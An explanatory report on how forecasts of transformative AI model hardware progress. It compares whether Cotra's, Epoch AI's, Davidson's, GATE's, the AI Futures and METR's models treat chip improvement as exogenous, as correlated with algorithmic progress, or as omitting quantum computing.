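# Hardware progress in forecasts of transformative AI: the assumption of independence and what it leaves out

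## How a forecast turns computer chips into dates, and what "independent" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Estimates of when it will arrive come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets and models that extrapolate the growth of computing power. Some of these estimates are for a related concept, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

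Computer chips matter most directly in models that extrapolate computing power, because the modeler has to supply a rate of chip improvement. Often that rate comes from past data and nothing else in the model can change it. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on how the rate enters the calculation and on which of several meanings people intend when they call hardware progress "independent" of AI.

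### Why forecasters count compute

"Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. In *GATE*, a paper that presents an economic model of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) trace compute-based forecasting to I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that human-level AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. That prediction was bold, because a clever enough algorithm might have needed much less.

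Moravec used the simplest form of the method. In 1976 he estimated that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the machine-vision systems of the day. If computing power doubles every two years, a gap of that size closes in about 40 years, which pointed to 2016. Erdil and colleagues call the prediction remarkably accurate. Some of the accuracy was probably luck, because the calculation left out bigger budgets and better algorithms, which both turned out to matter a great deal.

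Stronger support came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models. A model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text, falls as a power of the compute used in training, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same fraction (about 11 percent if the exponent is 0.05). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The tightest link between compute and performance therefore covers only part of what makes a current model capable.

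There is also a practical reason. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, separate how much compute the world will have from what that compute will be able to do. They consider the supply of compute more tractable because it has grown steadily for a decade or longer. So compute-based forecasts can project the growth of compute fairly reliably, but their estimates of how much compute transformative AI would need are much less certain.

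### From dollars to a date

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two conversions. Price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into the performance of a finished model. Put the budget in front and the result is the formula that compute-based forecasts share in one form or another:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

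Price-performance is how much computation one dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives it as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. A newer chip can cost more and still have better price-performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective.

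The total number of operations a chip performs is its peak speed multiplied by the number of seconds it runs and by the share of that peak it reaches in practice (its utilisation). Epoch AI's average for late 2025 is about 9 × 10¹⁰ sixteen-bit operations per second per dollar. At that average, a chip that ran for four years at a third of its peak would deliver around 4 × 10¹⁸ operations for each dollar of its price, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings. If running time and utilisation stay constant, the total per dollar grows at the same rate as the speed per dollar, so forecasters can use either.

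Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, if today's programs for solving logic puzzles are 300 times better than those of the 1990s, one unit of computation today does as much on that problem as 300 units did then. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. In an early use of the idea, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

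The correction is crude. Erdil and colleagues point out that an innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for an enormous one, and a single efficiency number can't represent both. The number also doesn't distinguish a technique that reproduces an existing capability with less compute from one that makes a new capability possible. They still keep the concept because they consider it a useful abstraction, and one that AI companies use in their own planning.

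Products of growth factors are awkward to compare, which is why forecasters work in logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log E = log S + log P + log A

where E is effective compute, S is spending, P is price-performance and A is algorithmic efficiency. In base ten, the logarithm of a growth factor counts orders of magnitude, that is, factors of ten. The 300,000-fold rise is 5.5 orders of magnitude, the 25-fold gain is 1.4, and together they make 6.9, which is 7.5 million again. Yearly rates work the same way. Moore's law, in the version where performance doubles every two years, comes to 0.151 orders of magnitude a year in Epoch AI's comparison of hardware trends, so a full factor of ten takes 6.6 years.

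A date needs one more ingredient, an assumed requirement: the effective compute at which transformative AI becomes possible. Call the distance between today's effective compute and that requirement the gap, in orders of magnitude. If the three growth rates hold steady, then

years to arrival = gap ÷ (sum of the three yearly rates)

Take a small case, with a gap of four orders of magnitude.

| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
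|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 |
| Price-performance of chips | 1.45× | 0.16 |
| Spending (illustrative) | 2× | 0.30 |
| Effective compute | 8.7× | 0.94 |

Four divided by 0.94 is about 4.3 years.

The chip figure is the best measured of these inputs. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 45 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, or 49 percent after adjusting for inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent on the adjusted figure. The unadjusted figure is the right one to use with budgets that aren't adjusted for inflation. Growth was uneven, however. Performance per dollar rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets, and performance on real workloads can be quite different.

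The algorithm figure is much less certain. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose median estimate is that better algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months. That is 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.8 to 6.3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts results from 38 benchmarks on one scale and gives a central estimate of six times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, but that figure concerns the cost of matching a capability that an earlier model already had. Three times a year looks cautious compared with the newer estimates. At six times a year, the base case shortens to 3.2 years.

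Algorithmic progress is much more uncertain than chip progress. In orders of magnitude per year, the range from 1 to 50 for algorithms runs from 0 to 1.7, while the interval for chips runs from 0.13 to 0.22.

Companies and governments choose how much to spend, so the factor of two is only an illustration. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware investment has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. They multiply this by 1.5 for chips and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25 times a year, which they round down to one order of magnitude, though they add that the actual rate may well be higher. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. If it stopped growing, chips' share of the total growth would rise from about a sixth in the base case to a quarter.

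The compute requirement itself is far more uncertain. The best-known attempt to estimate it, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, spread its probability from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. At the base-case rate, each extra order of magnitude adds roughly a year to the forecast. A careful treatment of chips can still matter, because it changes the forecast speed at which effective compute moves through that range, wherever the requirement lies.

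### Three things "independent" can mean

The formula is an accounting identity, so it doesn't require its factors to be independent. It would hold even if every advance in algorithms caused an advance in chips. Even price-performance depends partly on demand. If buyers rush for scarce chips and sellers raise their margins, a dollar buys less computation although the engineering has not changed. Forecasters assume independence when they project each factor without considering the others, which they can do in three ways.

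"Independent" most often means that hardware is exogenous, so its growth is set outside the model and depends only on the date. In the base case, chips improve by a factor of 1.45 a year whether AI systems are useless to chip designers or do most of the designing. The alternative is to make the growth of price-performance endogenous, so that it depends on research effort, and to let AI add to that effort. *GATE* includes a version of this feedback, in which investment in hardware research improves chips and the economic growth from AI pays for more investment. An exogenous trend leaves out any acceleration caused by AI. If its rate is constant, it is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, whereas feedback could bend the line upward as AI improves.

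"Independent" can also be a claim about uncertainty. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rates can give each one a probability distribution, have a computer draw a value from each, calculate the arrival date, and repeat this thousands of times. If the draws are independent, a decade of fast chip progress is as likely to come with slow algorithmic progress as with fast. In reality, the two may be correlated because they share causes. An investment boom pays for both chip engineers and AI researchers, and a financial crash would hurt both fields, even if AI were never used to design chips.

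Correlation changes the spread of the forecast more than its middle. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances, and independent draws set the covariances to zero. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 orders of magnitude a year for algorithms, 0.10 for spending and 0.05 for chips. Independent draws give the total a standard deviation of 0.19. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair raises it to 0.25, while the average stays at 0.94. Independent draws therefore give less weight to futures in which all three advance quickly or all three stall.

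Some forecasts use single numbers for their inputs instead of drawing them from distributions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the report did this for chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so its final distribution of dates left out the uncertainty about them. The comment also suggests that anyone who expects slower chip progress should be conservative about anything that depends on hardware, potentially including algorithms, which is an argument for treating the two as correlated. Its author concluded that the dates should be later and more uncertain. A reader replied that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely. This is right about the effect of a wider spread, but the later dates came from the author's separate view that chip progress would be slow.

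The remaining sense is omission, where the model has no term for a technology. Forecasts usually treat quantum computing this way. They therefore leave out a possible event, which cannot appear even in the tails because no draw can produce it. For successors to today's chips, however, it is somewhat unclear what counts as omission. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on forecasting, notes that integrated circuits have dominated for about 50 years, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and names optical and quantum computing as possible next steps. A forecaster who extends a price-performance trend that ran through several of those changes implicitly assumes that something will take over when silicon reaches its limits. That assumption can cover a new device that does the same arithmetic for less money, but it does not obviously cover a machine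 whose work makes little sense in FLOP per dollar.

A forecast can be independent in one of these senses and not in another. It might assume that chips improve on a fixed trend but draw correlated growth rates, or model the feedback from AI to chips in detail but leave out quantum computers.

### Quantum computers and other unusual hardware

An AI chip is an ordinary digital computer, with bits that are each either 0 or 1, as in any laptop, but it is designed mainly for parallel arithmetic. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The parts of each multiplication can be computed at the same time, so a GPU has a great many arithmetic units that work in parallel.

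A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are physical systems such as trapped ions or small superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, which physicists describe with a pair of numbers called amplitudes. Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 300 qubits require more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Measuring the qubits yields only one string of n bits, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and report the right one. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. These include simulating molecules and, most famously, factoring large numbers, whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. Qubits are also easily disturbed,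 so engineers combine many physical qubits into one error-corrected "logical" qubit.

A quantum computer might need vastly fewer steps than any ordinary machine on a suitable problem, but it offers no advantage on most others. A forecaster therefore can't treat it as a faster GPU and add a single growth factor to the price-performance row.

Photonic chips, which compute with light instead of electric current, do fit there. Beams pass through a mesh of tiny optical components that combine them, and the brightness or phase of the output encodes the result of a matrix multiplication. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout, with memory and processing side by side and artificial neurons that use energy mainly when they fire. Some of them suit a different kind of neural network from the ones that dominate AI today, so for those chips, cheaper hardware would help only alongside new algorithms.

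## How the main forecasting models treat hardware

Forecasters projected hardware progress as a trend long before anyone modeled AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg as pioneers of forecasts based on the brain. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Computing power was the only thing that changed over time in these forecasts, so nothing in the calculation could speed up or slow down its growth.

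Later modelers added budgets, algorithms and eventually AI systems that do research, and each time they had to decide whether the addition should affect chips. A major model in 2023 and another in early 2025 included feedback from AI to chips. Two prominent models since then have gone back to treating hardware as an external input.

### Hardware as an explicit input

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) thought that most theories about intelligence explosions and lost jobs were too vague to test or extrapolate, and wanted models with stated inputs. Brundage called hardware, one of these inputs, an "independent variable". The phrase is easy to misread because, in statistics, an independent variable is just an input that helps to explain an outcome, and two such inputs can be closely related.

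Brundage described four connections between hardware and software. Faster chips let a given algorithm perform better, for instance by training a larger network on more data. Better software lets a system use more chips at once, as DistBelief did in 2012 by spreading the training of one network over a large computing cluster. Either kind of progress can make the same task run faster. Faster chips also let researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

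All four connections concern how chips affect AI software or how well software uses the chips it has. None describes better AI leading to better chips. Brundage asked modelers to consider uncertainty about future hardware, but left the model's structure and parameters to later work. The link through experiments reappears in models from 2025 and 2026, where it is the main way hardware affects algorithms.

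### Fixed trends

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is called "biological anchors" because Cotra based its compute requirement on estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the report that Cotra treated compute as a key bottleneck, which turns a vague question about AI into one about a measurable quantity.

The model describes chips with three numbers, none of which depends on what AI systems do. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and price-performance cannot rise above 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Halving the price every 2.5 years raises price-performance by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, so chips would take about 53 years to reach the ceiling. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, so it uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

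According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra worked mostly on the compute requirement and spent relatively little time on chip prices, algorithms and spending. That was sensible, because estimates of the requirement spanned 26 orders of magnitude. But the starting level for chips turned out to be low. The earlier estimate from Epoch AI's data for late 2025, about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, is ten times Cotra's figure, though this moves the arrival date by only about a year. Chips alone therefore can't explain why a forecast centered on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts it.

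Cotra's model has no term for quantum computers. It partly accounts for other new hardware, because Cotra cited novel technologies such as optical computing in arguing that computing prices would fall in the long run.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) separated the inputs differently, by asking forecasters about hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency in separate questions. Forecasters could revise their answers until the end of October 2022. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the median answers with Cotra's inputs. Each median may be a good forecast of its own quantity, but the medians don't show how each forecaster's answers were related. For example, someone who expected an AI boom might have given high answers to all three questions. The hardware question also asked for the lowest price of a billion operations per second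 on "a widely-used processor", so forecasters who expected useful quantum computers could not include them in their answers.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) has much the same structure as Cotra's but uses distributions where Cotra used single numbers. It derives its compute requirement from scaling laws rather than from comparisons with the brain. The requirement is roughly the training compute a model needs before an expert judge would have to read at least a scientific paper's worth of text to tell the model's work from a person's.

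For chips, Epoch AI extends the historical trend in the speed of top GPUs and adds gains from specialisation, such as more parallel circuits and lower-precision arithmetic. The median gain from specialisation is 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, up to a cap of 250 times. (The appendix prints a maximum in the formula where a cap needs a minimum, presumably by mistake.) The model then converts speed into operations per dollar with an assumed GPU price of $5,000 and a working life of

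1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1) years

where r is that year's growth in chip speed. At 30 percent growth a GPU lasts three years, while with no growth it lasts twelve. Faster progress therefore partly offsets itself, because owners replace their chips sooner. This is a link inside the hardware part of the model, however, and AI has no influence on r.

Each simulation draws spending growth, economic growth, algorithmic progress and specialisation separately. World output limits the training budget, but AI doesn't raise world output, so AI can't lead to better chips indirectly through economic growth either. The resulting dates range from 2025 at the 10th percentile to 2084 at the 90th.

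Epoch AI warns that an extrapolative model like this one may produce a wider range than an endogenous model and may overstate the chance of very long timelines. This is probably because slow simulations stay slow in the model, whereas if AI could help with research, partly capable systems would speed up many of them before they reached the 2080s. Separate draws, however, narrow the range. The model therefore contains two kinds of independence whose errors partly cancel, and Epoch AI does not estimate which error is larger.

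### Multiplying probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used conditional probabilities instead of growth curves. They listed ten events required for transformative AGI by 2043, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these estimates to get 0.4 percent.

This method does allow for dependence between steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the odds of war and regulation, for example, because they were imagining a world in which AGI was close. Inside the step about cost, though, they treated hardware and algorithms as unrelated. The step requires AI to do a person's work for less than $25 an hour. They gave chips a 50 percent chance of becoming about 10 times more cost-effective, 40 percent for 100 times, 6 percent for 1,000 times and 2 percent for 10,000 times or more. They then spread the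 compute needs of an AGI evenly over ten ranges, each a tenfold step apart. A tenfold improvement in chips is enough only if compute needs fall in the lowest range, a hundredfold improvement is enough for the lowest two, and so on:

0.50 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.156

which they report as 16 percent. The calculation is simple enough to show what dependence would do. If better chips always came with lower compute needs, the step would rise to 20 percent. If better chips always came with higher needs, it would fall to 8 percent. The final answer would move only between about 0.2 and 0.5 percent, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the individual probabilities, and correlation hardly matters.

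Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use judgment to estimate AI's influence on chips. They doubt that AI will accelerate hardware quickly, because energy efficiency is close to limits set by semiconductor physics, but the upper end of their range allows for new design tools and unprecedented investment.

They are also unusual in putting a probability on new kinds of hardware. They list quantum, optical, magnetic and DNA computing among the candidates, and give a 20 percent chance that someone invents a mass-producible device better than the transistor by about 2035. If that happens, they put the chance that the device is more than ten times better at 5 percent, and the chance that industry can then scale it up in time at 30 percent, which makes the overall chance 0.3 percent. Some of their evidence is dated, such as the fall in quantum companies' share prices by April 2023. More importantly, the estimate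 covers only devices that would replace the transistor in the computers that run AGI. It excludes indirect contributions, such as a quantum computer helping engineers design better materials for ordinary chips.

### Models in which AI improves chips

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) made chip progress depend on research instead of the date. He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on how fast effective compute grows during that period, when AI is already doing part of the research.

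The hardware part is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research produces progress but each improvement takes more research than the last. Davidson fitted it to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research was associated with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software the figure was about 1.25, based on much weaker data. Cumulative hardware spending had recently been growing by about 5 percent a year, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 percent annual growth in FLOP per dollar, or a doubling about every three years.

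Davidson then assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. Annual spending on hardware research then grows by 17 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of world output. If cumulative spending also grew by 17 percent a year, the price-performance of chips would double every 0.8 years. But cumulative spending includes decades of past research, so its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10 percent, and the extra money alone speeds up hardware progress only gradually.

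The stronger effect comes from automation. Davidson divides research into tasks and uses a standard economic formula for how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the work done on each task. Because AI workers can far outnumber people, work on the automated half can grow further still, and Davidson estimates a total gain of two to eight times. The same reasoning applies to software research, hardware research and the economy as a whole.

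Hardware research also needs equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson estimates that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up the research about a hundredfold, but calls this a wild guess. The model also includes a delay between research and the production of new chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories.

The median simulation results give a good picture of what feedback does to the trend:

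| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years |

A fixed trend would be nearly right for most of the decade before full automation, but badly wrong in the last two or three years. Davidson's list of the seven parameters that matter most for the speed of the transition has the returns to software research in fourth place and omits the returns to hardware research. So although the model has a complete feedback loop through chips, other assumptions affect its results more.

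Davidson's model is also the clearest exception to independent draws. Its simulations include a strong correlation between the growth of investment in different areas, so when spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research usually does too. Davidson suspects that the correlations are too strong and make the extreme outcomes too extreme, although the sampling method has the opposite effect because it keeps each parameter within fixed bounds. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that compute and algorithms have both progressed faster than Davidson's model predicted, which is consistent with a correlation between them but is only one case.

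Quantum computers do not appear, since hardware enters the calculation only as FLOP per dollar.

*GATE* makes both technologies respond to investment with a pair of matching equations. For hardware efficiency H, the operations per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, the growth rate is

(dH/dt) ÷ H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ(H)

Here I is investment in hardware research, and θ sets how effective that investment is. The exponent λ controls how much extra progress comes from spending more at once. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as chips improve. Software efficiency S (*GATE*'s name for algorithmic efficiency) has an equation of the same form with its own parameters.

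Leave out the last factor for a moment. If investment grows at a steady rate, H can grow steadily only when the rise in I^λ exactly balances the fall in H^(−φ), which means

growth of H = (λ ÷ φ) × growth of I

The ratio corresponds to returns to research in Davidson's model. If it is set to five to match Davidson's estimate, chips improve by about 50 percent a year when research budgets grow by 10 percent a year.

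The factor Λ(H) slows hardware progress as it approaches a physical ceiling. It is the fraction of the original distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. If the ceiling starts six orders of magnitude away, then after three orders of magnitude of progress, chips improve half as fast as they would without this factor.

In *GATE*, AI affects H only through money. The model's planner, an imaginary decision-maker who invests to maximize the value of consumption over time, can put part of the extra output from automation into chip research. The hardware equation does not include AI workers. Erdil and colleagues chose total investment as the input to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately, and they argue that this choice becomes more fitting as research relies less on people. A drawback is that a research dollar buys the same effort whether AI researchers are expensive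 or nearly free, unless the user changes the parameters. Davidson's model divides hardware and software research into tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes *GATE* the same way, but *GATE*'s equations contain only a research budget.

*GATE* also distinguishes better chips from more computing power. An improvement in software applies at once to every chip in use, so doubling S would immediately double effective compute. An improvement in hardware, H, applies only to chips bought afterwards, so it has no effect until they arrive. The stock of compute loses about 30 percent of its capacity a year through wear and obsolescence. The cost of adding to it rises faster than the square of the rate of expansion, because new factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized suppliers.

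A basic run of *GATE* has no random draws. Hardware and software still tend to advance together, because the same planner pays for both out of the same economy. An optional setting adds uncertainty about how much compute automation requires.

The model can represent new kinds of hardware only in a limited way. Users can raise the ceiling on H to represent a better technology, as long as its benefit is to make ordinary computation cheaper. The model separately limits total usable compute to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is what CMOS, the technology used in today's chips, could deliver at its theoretical best efficiency with 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The model doesn't let a more efficient technology exceed that limit, but the limit is so high that this hardly affects arrival dates.

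### Compute as a supplied series

After *GATE*, prominent forecasts turned to the narrower question of when AI will automate AI research. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, usually called the AI Futures Model, extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It tracks two research skills, coding and "research taste", which is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Its inputs include a projection of the leading AI project's compute. The model has no separate equation for chip prices, and AI cannot change the compute projection.

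In the model, compute affects software progress because researchers need it for experiments. The previous model lacked this link, and including it added about a year to the forecast time until an AI can do all of a project's coding. The influence goes only from chips to algorithms, as in Brundage's list.

The authors say they leave out the automation of hardware research and chip production, and they don't treat the omission as harmless. One author, Eli Lifland, raised the probability that superintelligence would follow within a year of full automation of coding from the model's 26 percent to 30 percent, and the probability that it would follow within three years from 43 to 60 percent. Lifland's two main reasons were the missing feedback from hardware and the economy, and the possibility that AI projects would shift to research that needs less compute. The larger change at three years makes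 sense if chips take longer to improve than software. Because Lifland accounted for the feedback in the final forecast rather than in the model's equations, others can't easily check its size.

The simulations correlate how fast AI improves at coding with how fast it improves at research taste. The authors describe no such correlation for hardware. Their January 2026 edits addressed the dates and how the forecasts had changed, but did not revise the treatment of compute.

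In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a reduced version with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives the whole mechanism in two equations. The first says how fast algorithmic efficiency S grows:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. As f rises, people move to the remaining tasks, so each one gets more attention. A higher β makes further progress harder. The second equation makes f rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases.

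C follows a set schedule. It grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, and then its yearly growth falls gradually from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058. The schedule combines spending and chip quality, so the model has no separate figure for chips. If price-performance keeps rising 1.45 times a year, the rest of the growth before 2029, about 1.8 times a year, has to come from higher spending. By about 2050 total compute would be growing more slowly than price-performance does now, so either chip progress would have slowed or spending would be shrinking. This makes little difference to the median forecast of 2032.

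With the exponents in the middle of METR's ranges, ζ is about 0.7, so the scheduled growth in compute, a factor of 2.6 a year, nearly doubles research output each year even without further automation by AI. METR finds that the balance between labor and compute has little effect on the dates because both grow so quickly, labor through automation and compute through the schedule.

METR draws the basic parameters independently, although a later conversion makes α and ζ depend on each other. Every simulation appears to use the same compute schedule, so hardware would add nothing to the spread of dates. This is a stronger simplification than drawing hardware independently. METR's test of which parameters matter most also varies only the other inputs, so it can't show how much the forecast depends on hardware.

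Work from later in 2026 follows the same pattern. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that AI could advance hardware as well as software, but concentrates on software because new chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models labs that slow down or pause, and assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever a lab does. A lab that pauses therefore has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability. This assumption matters for policy because, if chip progress depended partly on AI, a pause that all labs joined would also slow the growth of compute, and the labs would resume with less of it than the model predicts.

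### How far "usually independent" holds

The table compares the models on the three meanings of independence.

| Model | Is hardware exogenous? | Is its uncertainty separate? | Is quantum computing missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage (a proposal for models) | Yes, with links from hardware to software | Left open | Yes |
| Cotra, biological anchors | Yes, a fixed price trend | Single numbers, so no draws | Yes; the trend can cover optical chips |
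| XPT tournament | Left to each forecaster | Yes, separate questions | Yes, because of the question's wording |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Yes, an extrapolated trend | Yes, separate draws | Yes |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Mostly; AI's effect is a matter of judgment | Yes, within the cost step | No; about 0.3% for all new technologies |
| Davidson | No; AI automates hardware research | No; investment growth is correlated | Yes |
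| *GATE* | No; AI raises research budgets | No draws in a basic run; one economy funds both | Yes |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Yes, a compute series, with later adjustment by hand | No hardware correlation described | Yes |
| METR | Yes, a compute schedule | One schedule for all runs | Yes |

"Usually" is barely accurate for the first meaning. Of the seven full forecasting models (excluding Brundage's proposal and the tournament), four treat hardware entirely as an outside input, two let AI change it, and one, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, allows for AI's effect informally. These are well-known models, not a random sample, so the count is only a rough guide. Adding the later innovation-network model by Davidson and co-authors would narrow the already small gap between the four and the exceptions. The exceptions also include the two models that represent the wider economy in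 most detail.

Since 2023, several modelers have assumed that compute drives algorithmic progress by enabling experiments. A forecast of what happens if compute growth slows depends on the same link. These modelers usually leave out the reverse effect, in which better AI leads to better chips.

Fewer models include correlated uncertainty than feedback, and Davidson's simulations are the one clear case for hardware. The models almost entirely omit quantum computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give it part of a 0.3 percent probability, as a possible replacement for the transistor, and none of the models includes a quantum computer that works alongside ordinary chips.

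## The case for treating hardware as a given trend

Modelers who treat chip progress as a given trend often know that AI could change it. They leave this effect out because they expect it to be too slow to change when transformative AI arrives, or because they doubt that anyone can estimate it well enough to improve the forecast. Some also argue that past trends already include much of the effect, and that algorithms now matter far more than chips.

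### Chips respond slowly

A lab can use a better algorithm almost as soon as someone finds it, but engineers need a year or more to design a better chip, and manufacturers then have to produce and deliver it. If existing factories are full, manufacturers also have to build new ones, which takes about two years according to *GATE*. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. It estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running.

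Suppose that design takes 18 months, manufacturing 6 and installation 3. If AI gave chip designers a new kind of help in December 2026, the resulting chips would start running in March 2029, and a lab would still have to train a model on them before they led to better AI. In the earlier worked example, effective compute took 4.3 years to grow by four orders of magnitude, or 3.2 years with faster algorithmic progress. The better chips would therefore have only one or two years to affect the date. Under METR's median forecast of mid-2032, they would have about three. The lag is therefore a good reason to ignore feedback in a forecast for 2028 but a fairly poor one in a forecast for 2035.

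The argument also assumes that AI starts helping now. Chips that reach data centers in 2027 and 2028 come from designs that engineers began in 2025 or 2026, so those chips will benefit from any help AI gave the engineers then.

A successful lab can also increase its compute without any new chip design, by buying more of the chips that exist. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In principle, they could have quadrupled their compute by taking over everyone else's. That would be a one-time gain of 0.6 orders of magnitude and would not improve price-performance. Still, the ability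 to buy existing chips weakens the case for a fixed compute schedule like METR's, because success can increase a lab's compute within months.

### How long old chips hold back a new design

A better chip design improves only newly bought chips, so it would take years to make much difference if most of the world's chips were old.

In fact the stock is very young. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Chips that were already running a year ago therefore make up at most 1 ÷ 3.3, or 30 percent, of today's total, and the rest are less than a year old:

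1 − 1 ÷ 3.3 = 0.70

The share of young chips is even higher if old ones wear out. With *GATE*'s yearly loss of 30 percent, it comes to 79 percent.

At this growth rate, a new design could make up half of all capacity seven months after the first chips started running, if buyers bought nothing else. Real changeovers take longer because factories keep making the old design for a while. Adding those seven months to the 27 months of design and manufacture in the example above gives a total delay of 34 months, of which old stock accounts for only about a fifth.

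This result depends on rapid growth, however:

| Yearly growth of the stock | Share less than a year old | Time for a new design to reach half of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 70% | 7 months |
| 2× | 50% | 12 months |
| 1.25× | 20% | 37 months |

The last two rows match METR's schedule for 2030 and 2058. The argument from old stock is weak today, but it would become serious if the building boom ended.

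### What past trends already contain

Chip designers have used computers for decades to lay out circuits, simulate them and check them for errors, so each generation of chips has helped engineers design the next. A price-performance trend that covers those decades already reflects that help. A modeler who keeps the historical rate and adds a boost for automated design may count some of it twice.

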